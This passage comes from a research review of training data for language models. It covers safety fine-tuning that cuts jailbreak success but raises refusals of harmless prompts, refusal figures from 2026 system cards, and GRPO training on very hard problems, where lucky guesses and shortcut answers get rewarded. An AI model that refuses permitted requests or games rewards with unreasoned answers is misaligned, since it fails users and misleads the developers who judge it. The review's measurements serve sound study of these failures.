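Training the 8B model on only the hardest half cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to 2.1%, but the model then refused 32.0% of plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. It also refused more than 80% of harmless prompts with elaborate framings. Training on a control set of the same number of plain harmless prompts barely changed refusals of plain prompts, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the rise. Fine-tuning in general may explain part of the safety gain on the 3B model, because training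 on the control set also cut attack success on WildJailbreak there, from 20.1% to 11.8%.

The difficulty of the harmful prompts wasn't the main cause of over-refusal either, since a random half of the pool produced about as much of it as the hardest half. On WildJailbreak's framed harmless prompts, replacing the hardest half with a random half lowered the 8B model's refusals by 5 points, while adding harmless prompts lowered them by 35. The main exception was the 3B model on plain prompts, where it refused 55.1% after training on the hardest half and 43.5% after training on the random half.

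A random half of the pool should share about half its prompts with the hardest half, which weakens this comparison. By a rough calculation from the published distribution of scores, the average share of harmful responses is 38% for the 8B model's hardest half and 21% for a random half. Training on the easiest half would be a stronger test of whether difficulty matters.

### How mixing changes the balance

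Adding harmless prompts with elaborate framings, one for one, reduced the 8B model's refusals of plain prompts to 14.3% but raised attack success on WildJailbreak to 5.1%. The mixture contained no plain prompts, so the reduction in refusals carried over from the framed ones.

Mixing weakened safety more on some tests than on others. For the 8B model on WildGuardMix, the attack success rate was 3.2% before training, only slightly lower with Hard-Mixed (2.9%), and higher with Random-Mixed (4.4%). These results contradict Gupta and colleagues' description of attack success after mixing as well below the original model's on all three tests.

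Once the data included harmless prompts, the difficulty of the harmful ones mattered more. Hard-Mixed blocked more attacks than Random-Mixed on WildJailbreak for both models, but it also refused 11 to 19 points more of the framed harmless prompts. The team suggests that a random half, which includes easier attacks, teaches finer distinctions between harmful and harmless requests. Hard-Mixed may also just make a model more likely to refuse any prompt with an elaborate framing, which would increase both blocked attacks and refusals of harmless prompts.

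Which training set is best depends on how many needless refusals a developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer. Suppose the 8B model receives equal numbers of attacks and framed harmless requests, and makes errors at the rates measured on WildJailbreak. Leaving the model as it is is then best for a developer who would accept fewer than about two refusals. Random-Mixed is best between about two and seven, Hard-Mixed between seven and twelve, and Hard above twelve. If framed harmless requests outnumber attacks by a hundred to one, each threshold is a hundred times higher.

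These results come from two models in the same family and a single random seed. The effect of adding harmless prompts is large and appears in both models, so it is more believable than the smaller differences between the hardest half and a random half.

### Why harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones

Gupta's team chose framed harmless prompts because over-refusal mostly occurs on prompts that look like attacks. A model that refuses every elaborately framed prompt already answers plain harmless ones, so training on more of those would change it little. It wrongly refuses framed harmless prompts, so training on them counters the habit of refusing because of the framing alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced dialogues worked similarly, because the model could not use the presence of a challenge alone to determine whether to switch answers.

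The number of matched prompts also matters. If the training data had one framed harmless prompt for every nine framed harmful ones, a model that refused every elaborately framed prompt would still be right on 90% of them. With equal numbers of each, it would be right on half.

None of the five training sets combined harmful prompts with plain harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't directly show that matched prompts work better. A developer could test this by replacing the framed harmless prompts in Hard-Mixed with the same number of plain ones.

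Mixing also left a lot of over-refusal in place. Hard-Mixed still refused about half of the framed harmless prompts on the 8B model and about two-thirds or more on the 3B model. This may be partly due to how the team selected harmless prompts. They sampled four responses to each prompt and dropped it if all four were refusals, because they needed a helpful response to train on. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time on average. If it had been equally likely to refuse every prompt, all four responses would have been refusals for about 0.1% of prompts, but the team dropped 9%. The refusals were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, and the filter removed those the model refused most consistently. A developer could keep those prompts by getting helpful answers from another model or from people.

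### How much safety data to add

Safety data is also used to stop fine-tuning on ordinary tasks from weakening a model's existing refusals. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public datasets. The table gives average attack success across the seven tasks.

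| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | **4.3%** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | **4.6%** |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | **30.0%** |

The selected examples are ones where the dataset's response is a much clearer refusal than the model's own. To measure this, the researchers compared the model's internal representation of each prompt and response with its average representation of known refusals and of known harmful answers. A refusal score *R* is higher when the representation is closer to the refusals. They then ranked each example by

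$$\text{score} = R(\text{prompt},\ \text{dataset's response}) - R(\text{prompt},\ \text{model's own response})$$

and kept the highest-scoring examples.

Training on randomly chosen BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe, likely because some of the dataset's responses comply with harmful requests. Much of the benefit of selecting examples may come from removing those responses. Another method kept only refusals of harmful prompts and balanced them across topics. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 59.2% to 27.9% without considering the model's own responses.

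Two other comparisons show more directly that a model's failures are useful for safety training. In one, the researchers ranked examples either by the dataset's response alone or by the full score, and trained on the top 100. With BeaverTails, Llama's attack success rate was 6.7% when they ranked by response alone and 3.2% when they used the full score. In the other, they used the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every prompt. For all three models, training on prompts the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on prompts it already refused. Neither comparison measured over-refusal, so the better safety scores may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

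Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data during fine-tuning on GSM8K and measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of prompts designed to detect exaggerated caution. They found that lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal. More safety data didn't always make the models safer. Adding more BeaverTails data increased attack success. A small amount of Aegis data helped considerably, but larger amounts sometimes reversed part of the gain.

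The GSM8K runs included 7,168 harmless examples, yet over-refusal still rose as the models became safer. This fits the idea that plain harmless data does little to separate the two rules, because a school mathematics problem looks nothing like a harmful request. The evidence is indirect, since none of these runs included matched harmless prompts for comparison, but it suggests that the share of harmless data is a poor guide to over-refusal unless a developer also knows what that data contains.

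### Harmless refusals in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic published a system card, a report on safety and other tests, for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The card compares refusals of direct harmless requests on sensitive subjects with refusals of harmless requests that include elaborate justifications or academic framing. The figures below are for English.

| Model | Direct harmless requests refused | Framed harmless requests refused |
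|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | **0.04%** | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **0.04%** | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | **0.04%** |

A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 over-refused less than Opus 4.6. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because people wrote the direct prompts and a model generated the framed ones. The direct set also includes questions about powerful explosives, which Opus 4.6 treated more cautiously than other subjects. These differences are unlikely to explain why Sonnet 4.5 refused about 200 times as many of the framed requests.

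Anthropic's explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed background story as a possible attempt to make a request seem more legitimate than it was, while Opus 4.6 focused on the information requested. Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer before answering cut its refusal rate on framed requests from 11.7% to 5.3%.

Opus 4.6 kept its refusal rate on harmless requests low while remaining strict with harmful ones. It responded safely to 99.2% of the harder versions of harmful requests, compared with 98.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Safety therefore doesn't require a fixed amount of over-refusal, though the comparison doesn't show which change in training made the difference.

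OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary warnings. OpenAI also used adversarial training against prompt injections while aiming to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. Improvement on both harmful and harmless requests is encouraging because image models have mostly lost clean accuracy when made more robust. But the GPT models differ in many ways besides their safety data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any particular data mixture.

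A low refusal rate on harmless requests can also come with weaker safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), the model refused none of the harmless test requests but responded safely to only 94.7% of the harmful ones, a lower rate than recent Claude models. With the instructions used on claude.ai, it responded safely to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Anthropic says it graded responses to harmful requests strictly, and that many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

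These tests measure refusals by the model itself, without the separate filters in Anthropic's products. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model soon after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a fault that was gone within days. Anthropic expects the filters for Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses, so a near-zero refusal rate in a system card can understate how often users fail to get an answer.

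## Why very hard problems give weak or misleading rewards in reinforcement learning

RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, so the model learns nothing about correctness from a problem until at least one rollout succeeds. On a very hard problem, successes are rare, and the few that occur may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

GRPO converts the scores of *G* rollouts on the same problem into advantages:

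$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *rᵢ* is 1 if rollout *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes a rollout's text more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when the advantage is negative, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage. The values for eight rollouts are as follows.

| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
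|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero. If only one succeeds, its advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or +2.65, which is 2.65 times what a correct rollout gets when half the group succeeds. The formula uses only the final score, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a sound solution.

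Some developers leave out the division. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), for example, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, so a lone success gets +0.875 and a success in an evenly split group gets +0.5, a ratio of only 1.75.

The division also changes how much each problem contributes to training. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, on average, GRPO multiplies a problem's gradient by a factor that depends on its pass rate. For groups of eight, the factor is 1.86 at a pass rate of 50% and 2.61 at a pass rate of 1%. The division therefore increases the weight of very hard problems relative to medium-difficulty ones by about 40%. But at a 1% pass rate, 92% of groups contain no success, so such a problem usually contributes nothing and occasionally produces a large update.

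Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. If no rollout succeeds, only that penalty is left, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the penalty can cause unlearning on hard prompts.

### Why shortcuts gain on hard problems

Suppose a model writes out its reasoning in 95% of rollouts and guesses without reasoning in the other 5%. The guesses are right 10% of the time on any problem. The answers it reaches by reasoning are right 80% of the time on an easy problem and 1% of the time on a hard one.

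| Problem | Bare answers among correct rollouts | Bare answers among wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7% | 19% |
| Hard | 34% | 5% |

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) derives that GRPO strengthens features that are more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones on the same prompt, and weakens features that are more common in wrong ones. Training on the easy problem therefore discourages guessing, while training on the hard problem encourages it. In a mixture these effects oppose each other, but in hard-only training nothing counteracts the guessing.

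In the same study, reinforcement learning produced far fewer invalid shortcuts than fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, because the model also learned from its failures. Comparing successful and failed rollouts is least informative when a group has only one success, since any quirk of that rollout then looks like a cause of success.

### Training on one level of difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested how much this matters by running GRPO on problems from the MATH training set, one difficulty level at a time, with the same rollout budget for each level. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

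| Model | Untrained | Full set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9% | 37.6% | 33.6% | **38.1%** | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1% | 46.7% | 43.0% | **47.6%** | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | **21.3%** | 20.8% | 20.8% | **21.3%** | 19.7% |

Training on the problems the model had failed in all eight attempts gave the worst result for every model. It slightly lowered the 7B Qwen model's score, while training on the full set raised it by more than ten points.

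The study also reports that training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set, but that advantage is less certain. The medium set in the table may already include the easy problems, because the main text defines medium as every problem solved at least once, while the appendix excludes those solved every time. The lead is also tiny. The 1.5B model led by 0.45 points and solved one more problem on AIME 2024, one of the five tests. That test has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the whole lead. Still, dropping the never-solved problems did no visible harm.

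### Training on a single problem

To find out where the damage came from, the study picked ten problems from each level and trained the 1.5B model on each one separately.

| Training problem | Lowest MATH-500 score | Highest MATH-500 score | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 64.0% | 31.1% |
| Easy | **65.0%** | 68.6% | 35.1% |
| Medium | 64.6% | **72.0%** | **35.5%** |
| Hard | 48.0% | 71.4% | 32.6% |

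All twenty runs on an easy or medium problem improved the MATH-500 score. Of the ten runs on a hard problem, three never earned a reward and changed the score little, four raised it, and three lowered it. The hard problem with the best result had a reward of 0.43 at the start of its run, so it was probably not very hard for this model.

In the worst run, the model lost 16 points, or 80 of the 500 test problems. Every run scored zero on the test problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, so the loss came entirely from problems the base model had solved at least once. Runs trained on a single very hard problem still ended slightly above the base model on average, but they risked a much larger loss than runs trained on an easy or medium one.

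One run shows how a model can come to rely on a shortcut. A geometry problem needed several steps of angle-chasing, but a rollout that gave only the final answer, 40, earned full reward. Over 58 updates, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC, another competition test. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 updates, before accuracy fell, so tracking response length would have given a developer some warning.

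Wrong reference answers can do similar damage. One of the study's examples is to find the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days. The reference answer is 41, the cost of a single day, but the correct total is 574. Only the rare rollout that leaves out the multiplication by 14 would earn a reward.

### What changed inside the model

The study then used a sparse autoencoder to look for these effects inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few pieces of text. Training on hard problems weakened more of the existing reasoning features than training on the other levels did. It also strengthened 35 features that the other levels did not, compared with five such features for easy problems and four for medium ones. A few of the 35 respond to words used in argument, such as "implies" and "assume", but according to the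 study, the rest are most likely statistical artefacts.

The contrast was clearer in the single-problem runs. Easy problems strengthened features linked to short calculations, and medium problems strengthened features for working steps such as "substituting" and "simplifying". Hard problems strengthened features for connecting words like "Therefore" and "so", which are common in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is valid. The study links this to longer responses, the opposite of what happened with the geometry problem. Both are plausible results of rewarding whatever the rare successful rollout happened to contain. However, the feature labels are based on the words that activate them, so they are better evidence of what the model writes than of how it reasons.

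### The hardest tenth of an easier dataset

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached the opposite conclusion about hard problems. They ranked problems by how often the base model solved them in a few attempts, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 updates on one tenth of the data at a time. These are the gains on GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
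|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | **34.2** |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | **39.4** |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | **37.3** |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems also gave the best results on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The proposed explanation is that models soon stop learning from easy problems. On GSM8K, rollouts received different rewards in 30% to 40% of updates on the hardest tenth, but in only 4% to 8% on the easiest tenth. The share of updates with differing rewards explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains across models and subsets.

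The large gap was between training on hard problems and training on easy ones. On GSM8K, every model trained on a random tenth, which mixes all levels, scored within five points of the same model trained on the hardest tenth, and Phi-4 came within about one point. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training only on easy problems, but much weaker evidence for training only on hard ones. A second experiment favours hard problems more clearly, with Qwen3-4B reaching 84% on GSM8K after training on the problems it usually got wrong and 77% after training on all of them. Neither experiment shows how training affected performance on problems the models could already solve, because Pikus and colleagues don't break their scores down by difficulty.

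The two studies define "hard" differently. Pikus's team took the hardest tenth of whatever pool they had, and GSM8K is a pool of grade-school problems. The MATH study used competition problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. The true pass rate is what matters for GRPO, because it determines how often a group contains both successes and failures.

| True pass rate | Chance of no success in eight | Chance that eight rollouts disagree |
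|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

A problem the model fails nine times in ten is hard, but more than half of its groups of sampled answers still give a gradient. Selecting problems that the model failed on all eight attempts includes some of these, but it also includes nearly all problems with pass rates of 1% or less.

Qwen3-4B solved 409 of 1,000 GSM8K training problems less than a quarter of the time, meaning at most once in five attempts. The hardest tenth probably consisted of problems it never solved in those attempts. But in 34% of updates, the rollouts on these hardest problems included both successes and failures, about what a constant pass rate of 5% would produce, so the model was capable of solving many of them.

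Some problems may have been hard only because of the answer format or a token limit. A 39-point gain means Qwen3-14B started at 61% or lower, which is surprisingly low for a model of its size on grade-school arithmetic.

The training settings also differed. Pikus's team give a formula for the advantage that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone success gets a smaller advantage. Their penalty for drifting from the reference model had a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 0.001 in the MATH study. Both choices should limit the damage from a lucky answer. Nobody has compared the two definitions of "hard" under the same settings, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the problems.

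### Adding hard problems when the model is small

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, tested whether it is worth including hard problems when training small models. They trained Qwen2.5 models on four subjects from MATH, using either all five difficulty levels or only levels 1 to 3. The full set gave lower overall accuracy for the 0.5B model (18.7% against 21.5%) and the 1.5B model (36.6% against 38.4%), and made almost no difference for the 3B model (47.0% against 46.9%).

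The smaller size of the dataset doesn't explain the advantage of training on levels 1 to 3. The 1.5B model did worse when trained on a random sample of all levels, matched in size to the easier set, than when trained on the full set.

The effect of adding hard training problems on accuracy on the easiest test problems depended on model size. Yadav and colleagues report that the 3B model scored 75.8% on level 1 after training on the full set and 70.9% after training on levels 1 to 3. Those figures weight the four subjects equally, although more than half of the level 1 problems are algebra. Weighting every problem equally narrows the gap.

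| Model | Level 1 accuracy, trained on levels 1–3 | Level 1 accuracy, trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | **51.2%** (124 of 242) | 41.3% (100) |
| 1.5B | 70.2% (170) | **72.7%** (176) |
| 3B | 77.7% (188) | **80.2%** (194) |

A difference of six problems could easily be chance. The ten-point loss for the 0.5B model is harder to attribute to chance, and it happened even though the full set contained all the easy problems. For a very small model, keeping easy problems in the mixture may not be enough if the hard ones add too much noise.

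The experiment had no run trained only on levels 4 and 5, so it can't show their effect alone. Its settings also made hard problems harder to learn from. With only four rollouts per problem, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails all four about two-thirds of the time. The team also capped responses at 768 tokens, and even the 3B model failed to give a readable answer to 13% of level 5 problems.

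### Rewards for wrong answers

Yadav's team also used a more complicated reward, which could have misled the models when every answer was wrong. They gave a correct answer 3 points at level 1 and 8 points at level 5, so that success on hard problems would count for more. The larger reward has almost no effect if training divides by the standard deviation, as their description of a normalised reward suggests. When a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend on how many rollouts got each score, not how far apart the scores are.

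The same division magnifies small differences among wrong answers. Their reward subtracted 0.2 points for a response of fewer than 100 tokens. If four rollouts on a hard problem are all wrong and one of them is short, the short one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. They would get the same advantages if the three longer answers were right and the short one wrong, so training pushes the model toward longer wrong answers as strongly as it would push it toward right ones.

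This may help explain a puzzling result in *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which ran GRPO on 958 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. After training on them, Llama3.2-3B still scored 0% on held-out problems of this kind, so it had presumably seen few successes, if any. But its accuracy on a set of questions about dates fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. The *Cog-DRIFT* reward includes up to 0.2 points for putting the answer in the required format. If the plain GRPO run used this reward too, groups with no correct answer could still have produced large updates.

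Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 31.9% on AIME 2024 and from 41.7% to 27.3% on AIME 2025, but rose from 23.6% to 31.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that occasional lucky successes made the model overfit to a few problems, which would explain the losses better than the gain.

### Slow learning on problems the model sometimes solves

A model learns slowly from very hard problems even when it occasionally solves them. Chakma and colleagues tracked a 0.5B model during GRPO training on their 1,023 problems. Per 100 updates, the average reward rose by 0.38 on easy problems, by 0.11 on harder but learnable ones, and by 0.04 on a group that Chen, He and Zhao had earlier called unlearnable. The model therefore improved even on the "unlearnable" problems, but at about a third of the rate for the harder learnable ones.

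Which problems belong in that group is much less certain. The group grew from 74 problems to 228 when only the rule for combining labels from five training runs changed. Most of this instability comes from sampling. Two evaluations of the same unchanged model disagreed about 81% as much as evaluations of separately trained models did. A few rollouts are therefore weak evidence that a particular problem can't be learned.

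Learning is slow partly because these problems seldom give a gradient. Each contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems and 5.3 for easy ones. This can't be the full explanation, because 35 of the 156 slow problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable one. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't shrink the slow problems' updates. It scaled up their gradients about 17% more than those from easy problems, as the arithmetic for lone successes would predict.

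Very hard problems may also give less useful gradients. Gradients from correct rollouts are 2.3 times as similar in direction between different easy problems as between different slow ones. The ratio drops to 1.5 when each problem's gradient comes from the same number of correct rollouts, so some of the gap was measurement noise. If the rest of the gap is real, progress on one very hard problem helps less with the next.

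### Filtering and larger groups

The simplest remedy is to filter by pass rate. Dropping problems with no successes saves computing time, but it doesn't remove those with a single lucky success. A developer could also skip any group with fewer than two correct rollouts out of eight, which caps the advantage of a correct rollout at +1.73. However, the model then also loses its first real successes on problems it is just beginning to solve.

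Filters need updating during training for the same reason. The model in Chakma's study later solved about half of the problems that had once yielded no reward, and a filter set before training could have removed those problems permanently. Filtering out problems the model always solves carries a separate risk that it will get worse at them.

Sampling more rollouts makes a success more likely, but the number needed rises quickly as the pass rate falls. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a developer needs 22 rollouts at a pass rate of 10%, 230 at 1%, and about 2,300 at 0.1%. Larger groups also dilute a lone success. Its advantage grows from 2.65 with eight rollouts to 7.94 with 64, but GRPO averages over the group, so its weight in the update falls from 0.33 to 0.12. However, larger groups are more likely to include several different successful solutions, which give a better comparison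 than one.

### Easier versions of hard problems

Rewriting the problems can produce more successes with less compute. The MATH study reversed its never-solved problems by hiding one number in the question, supplying the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. Training the 1.5B model on these versions gave an average of 36.9%, compared with 31.9% for the original hard problems. Training on the full set gave a similar result, which the study reports as 36.7% in one place and 37.6% in another.

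Rewriting a problem can introduce new errors. One of the study's examples starts from a problem about the roots of a quadratic equation, where a coefficient of 2 leads to the answer 9/2. The rewritten version gives 9/2 and asks for the coefficient, but the resulting equation, *z* + 2 + 1/*z* = 9/2, has two solutions, 2 and 1/2. The answer key lists only 2, so a model that correctly found 1/2 would earn no reward.

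Chen and colleagues instead kept the question the same and narrowed the range of possible answers. They made multiple-choice versions with four or ten options, and a fill-in version that reveals some of the answer's digits. The model still has to write out the full answer in every format. Training starts with four options and moves a problem to the next format once the model gets it right half the time.

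Qwen3-4B got 33.8% of the four-option versions right before training. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't find the answer, about two-thirds of those successes were luck, so this format creates many false signals as well as real ones. The later formats leave less room for guessing, which may be why the method still works. It raised Qwen's average on six tests from 35.9% to 40.9%, whereas plain GRPO on the same problems lowered it to 33.9%. Llama's average rose from 13.2% to 17.7% with the method and fell to 9.9% with plain GRPO.

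The team also had to discard all but 958 of the 8,922 problems that Qwen had failed 64 times. They kept only those where GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the reference. Many of the discarded problems were incomplete or had wrong reference answers, though some were probably just too hard for GPT-5.4. Llama scored 32.2% on MATH500 after training on the filtered problems and 24.2% after training on all of them, even though the filtered set was about a ninth of the size.

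Hints are another option when a dataset includes worked solutions. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reveals the first part of a solution only after the model has failed the problem in every rollout. It reveals more if the model keeps failing and takes hints away once the model succeeds. When a hinted attempt scores higher than all the unaided ones, the model trains on that attempt with the hint removed from the prompt.

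The benefit of a hint depends on how much it raises the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, eight unaided rollouts have about an 8% chance of including at least one success. If a hint raises the pass rate to 30%, replacing four of those rollouts with hinted ones increases that chance to 77%.

In a simulation with easy and hard problems, plain GRPO reached 99.1% on the easy ones and 0% on the hard ones, while the hinted method reached 99.5% on the hard ones without losing accuracy on the easy ones. When the hint always showed the full solution, the model learned to copy the answer from it and dropped to chance (1%) without it. Training directly on the reference solutions, some of which contained deliberate errors, reached 12.8%. With a real model, Qwen2.5-3B, the hinted method averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 19.7% for plain GRPO.

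A model may also forget less when the successful examples it trains on are its own. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from errors planted in their reasoning, a task where successes are rare at first. They had the model write corrections with the error pointed out, then trained it to produce those corrections without that help. The model assigned far higher probability to its own corrections than to ones written by GPT-5, so learning them required smaller changes to its weights and better preserved what it could already do. This is consistent with the drop Kordi's team saw when they fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, and it favours using hints to help the model reach its own solution over training it on solutions from elsewhere.

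## What happens to problems the model already solves when they leave training

A model answers every problem with the same weights, so an update that helps with one problem can change its answers to others. GRPO gets no reward gradient from a problem while every rollout on it is correct, so training on that problem can't correct the change until a rollout fails. That requires the problem to still be in the training data. Even then the correction can come late, and a run that makes a single pass through the data never returns to a problem.

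In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on three problems in turn. It then solved four related problems in all 64 attempts (16 each), but had slipped to 11 out of 16 on the first training problem, so they trained it on that problem again. Within 25 updates, its score on the four related problems fell from 64 to 22, a drop far too large to be sampling noise. After 200 updates, it solved the first problem every time but still solved the four related problems in only 23 of 64 attempts.

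Training on one problem at a time leaves nothing to counteract such changes, but even then the damage doesn't always occur. The 2-billion-parameter version of the model kept its score of 16 out of 16 on the first problem through both later stages.

### Measuring regression on solved problems

With ordinary training sets, the losses in accuracy are smaller and harder to separate from noise. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. After each update, they retested the problems that the model had just solved in all 16 rollouts. Accuracy on these problems averaged about 95%, and they attribute the drop from 100% to the update.

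Some of that drop is probably the false forgetting described earlier, since a problem with a true pass rate of 95% has a 44% chance of passing all 16 rollouts.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, define retention as the share of fully solved problems that the model still fully solves later:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|M_t\cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}$$

Here *M_t* is the set of problems with only correct rollouts at step *t*, and Δ is the number of steps until the retest. In 1,275 reviews of previously solved problems, 269 (21%) had both correct and incorrect rollouts. But a model that solves every problem 97% of the time would fail at least one of eight rollouts on 22% of them, so this figure alone doesn't show that training made the model worse. The reviews also include retests of problems on which the model had already failed some rollouts in an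 earlier review, which raises the percentage.

The team also counted validation problems that the model had solved at an earlier check but now got wrong. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates, but this count kept rising. Repeated testing would produce some of that rise by itself. If the model always has a 50% chance of solving a problem, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in ten checks, and the problem will then be included in the count at about half of the later checks.

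Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they returned the same solved problems to training either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 updates. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below its level with immediate return. Selection noise can't explain this, because both groups contained the same problems.

### Training on hard problems for longer

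Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested hard-only training directly in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH training set, dropped the problems the trained model never solved, and sorted the rest by how often it solved them. They then trained separate models with GRPO on the hard problems, the easy ones or the full set. The table shows pass@128, the percentage of test problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, after 512 updates.

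| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | **53.9** | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | **69.9** | 53.0 | **94.5** |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Hard-only training had a higher pass@128 than training on the full set on all three tests, so keeping easy problems in the data didn't protect this measure. However, pass@128 barely changes when a model becomes less reliable. If the model's success rate on a problem falls from 100% to 5%, it still has a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

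Average accuracy is more sensitive, and it fell on MATH-500 when the team extended hard-only training to 2,048 updates. Pass@128 also fell overall, although it kept rising on problems the original model had never solved. Short hard-only training was therefore mostly harmless here, but after longer training the model could solve some new hard problems and no longer solved some easier ones. These are single runs, and the team didn't report training on the full set for the same number of updates, so some of the damage may come from the longer training rather than the hard-only data.

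Models can also lose the ability to solve problems when training isn't limited to hard examples. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through ordinary RLVR and compared it with the base model on Olympiad problems, using 256 attempts per problem. Between updates 30 and 300, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 to 5, while the number of lost ones rose from 22 to 61. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes such losses to interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes the model less likely to produce correct solutions to others. The problems most at risk may therefore be those the model solves only occasionally, not the easiest ones.

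The Cui, Liao, Nguyen and Qin teams all left out the usual GRPO penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty might have reduced the losses.

### The ReMind review queue

Qin and colleagues' remedy, ReMind, brings solved problems back into training at regular intervals:

1. When all eight rollouts on a training problem are correct, ReMind adds the problem to a queue with a probability of 25%.
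2. At every fifth update, problems from the front of the queue replace a tenth of the batch. With a batch of 256, that is 25 problems, or about 2% of all training prompts.
3. The model makes new attempts at these problems, and training uses them like any others.
4. If all eight attempts are correct, the problem leaves the queue. If any are wrong, it goes to the back.

When the model solves a reviewed problem on every attempt, the review gives no gradient, but it shows that the model hasn't gotten worse at that problem. With eight attempts per review, only about 8% of reviews include a failure at a pass rate of 99%. At 90%, 57% do, so the correction gets stronger as the model gets worse.

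The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and averaged its scores on eight image-and-text benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.88 |
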